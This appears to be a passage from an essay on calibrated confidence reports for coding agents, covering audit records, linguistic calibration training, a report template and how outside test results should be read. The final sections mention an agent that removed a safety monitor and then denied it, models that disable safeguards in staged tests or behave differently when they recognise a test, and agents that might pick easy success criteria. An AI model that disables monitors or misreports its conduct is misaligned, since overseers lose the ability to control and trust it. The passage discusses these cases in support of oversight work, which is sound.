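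The number with a record helps when the first step has failed and the agent does not know how reliable its own work is. The record shows that patches with similar ratings failed 30% of the time, so this reviewer checks the patch. The agent's 85% rating is 15 points above the 70% success rate, a modest gap compared with those Kaddour and colleagues measured in coding agents. However, the record does not show where the fault is. Software should add the record from the team's own files, because the reviewer would have to verify a record that the agent wrote.

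The 120 earlier patches are a fairer test of the formats than a single faulty patch, since another patch with the same report might have worked. Merging them all unread would have let through 36 faults, for a loss of 180, compared with a loss of 120 from checking them all. The agent's 85% estimate leads to the wrong decision whether it appears as a range, a number or a flag, because none of these formats corrects the estimate.

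### Training a model on what readers conclude

Each of the six reports takes an estimate that the agent already has and puts it in a format. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions from it. By this definition, the model may use any words or numbers, as long as readers end up with calibrated probabilities.

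In the first stage of training, the model learns to write paragraphs that state how confident it is in its claims, such as an estimated 30% chance that a claim is true. The training examples combine several of the model's own answers to the same request, and claims that appear in most of the answers get more confident wording. In the second stage, a simulated reader uses the text to answer related questions and gives a probability for each answer. The model gets a higher reward when those probabilities score well against the correct answers under a proper scoring rule.

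Band and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Both simulated and human readers made significantly better calibrated predictions from its answers than from those of models trained for factual accuracy, and the answers were about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and medical questions and to biographies, which the training had not covered.

This method trains the model both to report its confidence and to make itself understood. It also lets the model state its confidence in each claim separately. A coding agent trained this way might write that it is 90% sure that one cancellation now gives one refund, but only 60% sure that two cancellations at once also give one refund, so the reviewer can see where to look.

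The reviewer then has to combine the 90% and the 60%. The patch works only if both claims are true, so its chance of working is between 50% and 60%, or 54% if the claims are independent. The reviewer may instead average the two numbers and get 75%, which is too high. Duan and colleagues cite research in which people who heard several probability words in one statement tended to average them. The agent should therefore also give a probability for the whole patch.

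The results may not apply to coding agents, because Llama 2 7B was writing about facts and the method depends on questions with known answers. If the reader used in training tends to underreact to confidence statements, the model may learn to exaggerate them, which would mislead an overseer who takes them literally.

### A combined template

The formats have different strengths, so a report can combine them. The following template keeps the defined event, the record and the account of requirements, and leaves out the word and the flag.

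| Part | Entry for the refund patch |
|---|---|
| Event | The patch stops the double refunds and causes no other fault that anyone finds within 30 days |
| Probability if the team merges it unchanged | 70% (the agent's own estimate was 85%) |
| Basis | The agent read the refund code and ran 212 existing tests and one new test, all of which passed (link to the command log) |
| Record on similar tasks | 84 of 120 payment patches that this model version rated at 80-90% worked, so the long-run rate is probably 62-78% |
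| Known shortfalls | The agent did not test two cancellations at once or the payment company's live system |
| Not covered | Faults found after 30 days; how the agent would behave on other tasks |

The team should define the event, because an agent that chose the definition could pick one that is easy to satisfy. The agent should give its estimate, the basis for it and its shortfalls. Software should then attach the log, look up the record and replace the agent's 85% with the success rate of similar patches. The report should keep both numbers so that an auditor can see how much the correction changed the probability.

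The range of 62-78% reflects a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, calculated with the formula for random audits. Even at a success rate of 78%, the chance of failure is 22%, which is above the 20% threshold, so the reviewer should check the patch. If only 14 of 20 recorded patches had worked, the rate would still be 70%, but the range would be 50-90%. The chance of failure could then be above or below the threshold, and the reviewer could see from the sample size how weak the evidence is.

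The line on shortfalls also shows what kind of doubt remains. Ulmer and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to chance or ambiguity from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, and note that methods for separating the two are often unreliable. The reviewer does not need to quantify either. A test can show whether two simultaneous cancellations cause a double refund, but if the shop's instructions do not specify whether a cancelled order should lose its discount, somebody has to ask.

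### Weaknesses of the template

If each report takes 45 seconds to read, 100 reports take 75 minutes, nearly as long as four 20-minute checks. Software can sort the patches by probability and show one line for each, with a link to the rest of the report. But many reviewers may not open the link, as in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, so the line should include the most serious shortfall as well as the probability.

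The numbers may also look more exact than they are. The 70% describes a group of patches, and this patch may not be typical of the group. Suppose the agent admitted in 40 of the 120 earlier reports that it had left a requirement untested, and 22 of those patches worked. Of the other 80 patches, 62 worked. The refund patch belongs with the 40, which had a success rate of 55%. That figure is more relevant, but its margin of error is about 15 points instead of 8. Dividing the group again, for example by programming language, would leave too few patches for a useful estimate.

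A reviewer may also count the same doubt twice by reading 70%, seeing an untested requirement, and lowering the probability further. Some of the 120 patches had the same kind of gap, so the 70% already reflects part of that risk. Software could prevent this by listing the kinds of gaps that the 70% already takes into account.

Records go out of date when the model changes. If eight patches a night fit the description, the team needs 15 nights to collect 120 and another 30 days to learn how the last ones turned out. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which incorporated the earlier model's coding abilities, four weeks later. A team that switched immediately would have done so before completing a record for the old model.

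A model can also change without getting a new name. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems at one of its settings in ChatGPT, then restored it in early February. A record has to include such settings as well as the model's name, but the team may not know that a provider has changed them.

When a new version arrives, the team can give the old version's record less weight. Suppose 17 of the new version's first 20 payment patches work. The results below depend on how much weight each of the 120 old patches gets.

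| Weight of each old patch | Calculation | Estimated success rate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | (84 + 17) / (120 + 20) | 72% | 28% |
| One tenth | (8.4 + 17) / (12 + 20) | 79% | 21% |
| None | 17 / 20 | 85% | 15% |

With a threshold of 20%, the reviewer should check the next patch under the first two weightings and merge it under the third. The right weight depends on how similar the two versions are, so no formula can supply it. Checking more of the new model's early patches would make the choice of weight matter less.

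The template also leaves out how much harm a failure would do, so the overseer's software has to apply the checking threshold and turn the probability into a flag. The overseer still needs to know what kind of failure is likely, because a wrong refund of a few dollars and the loss of every order record count equally as failures in the 70%. A failure that could cause severe harm therefore needs a separate line, even if it is unlikely.

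### Alignment claims without a record

The template has no suitable entry for a claim such as "I would never weaken a safeguard to make a test pass." If the agent wrote 99% beside it, readers might think the number came from the same method as the 70% for the patch. The 70% comes from 120 outcomes, but nobody has a comparable count of how systems with various aims behaved after making such a claim.

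The team could ask the agent to give no number and write "no basis for an estimate". This is honest, takes one line, and avoids false precision. However, it gives the overseer nothing to act on, and people who see the same line under hundreds of patches will probably stop reading it. Not mentioning reliability at all could be worse, because readers may take the omission as reassurance.

An agent can also report only its conduct and the results of outside tests. Under the refund patch, the agent might write that the command log shows no changes to existing tests or monitoring. It might add that an outside team staged 400 situations that gave this model version an incentive to disable a safeguard, and that the model did so twice. The overseer can check the first statement against the log and ask the testers about the second.

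An overseer could misread two failures in 400 as a 0.5% chance that the agent will disable a safeguard tonight. The testers' rate does not apply to ordinary work, especially if the model recognised that it was in a test. The October 2026 Model Spec tells GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation, but that instruction is not evidence that the model complies.

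Reporting conduct and test results is still better than giving no information, because two failures are a reason to restrict the agent's access or investigate further. But the evidence has to come from outside the agent, and the log has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor also denied doing so, and a report that relied on its account would have shown no problem. The entry should also state that it does not estimate the system's aims, so that readers do not mistake a log without failures for such an estimate.
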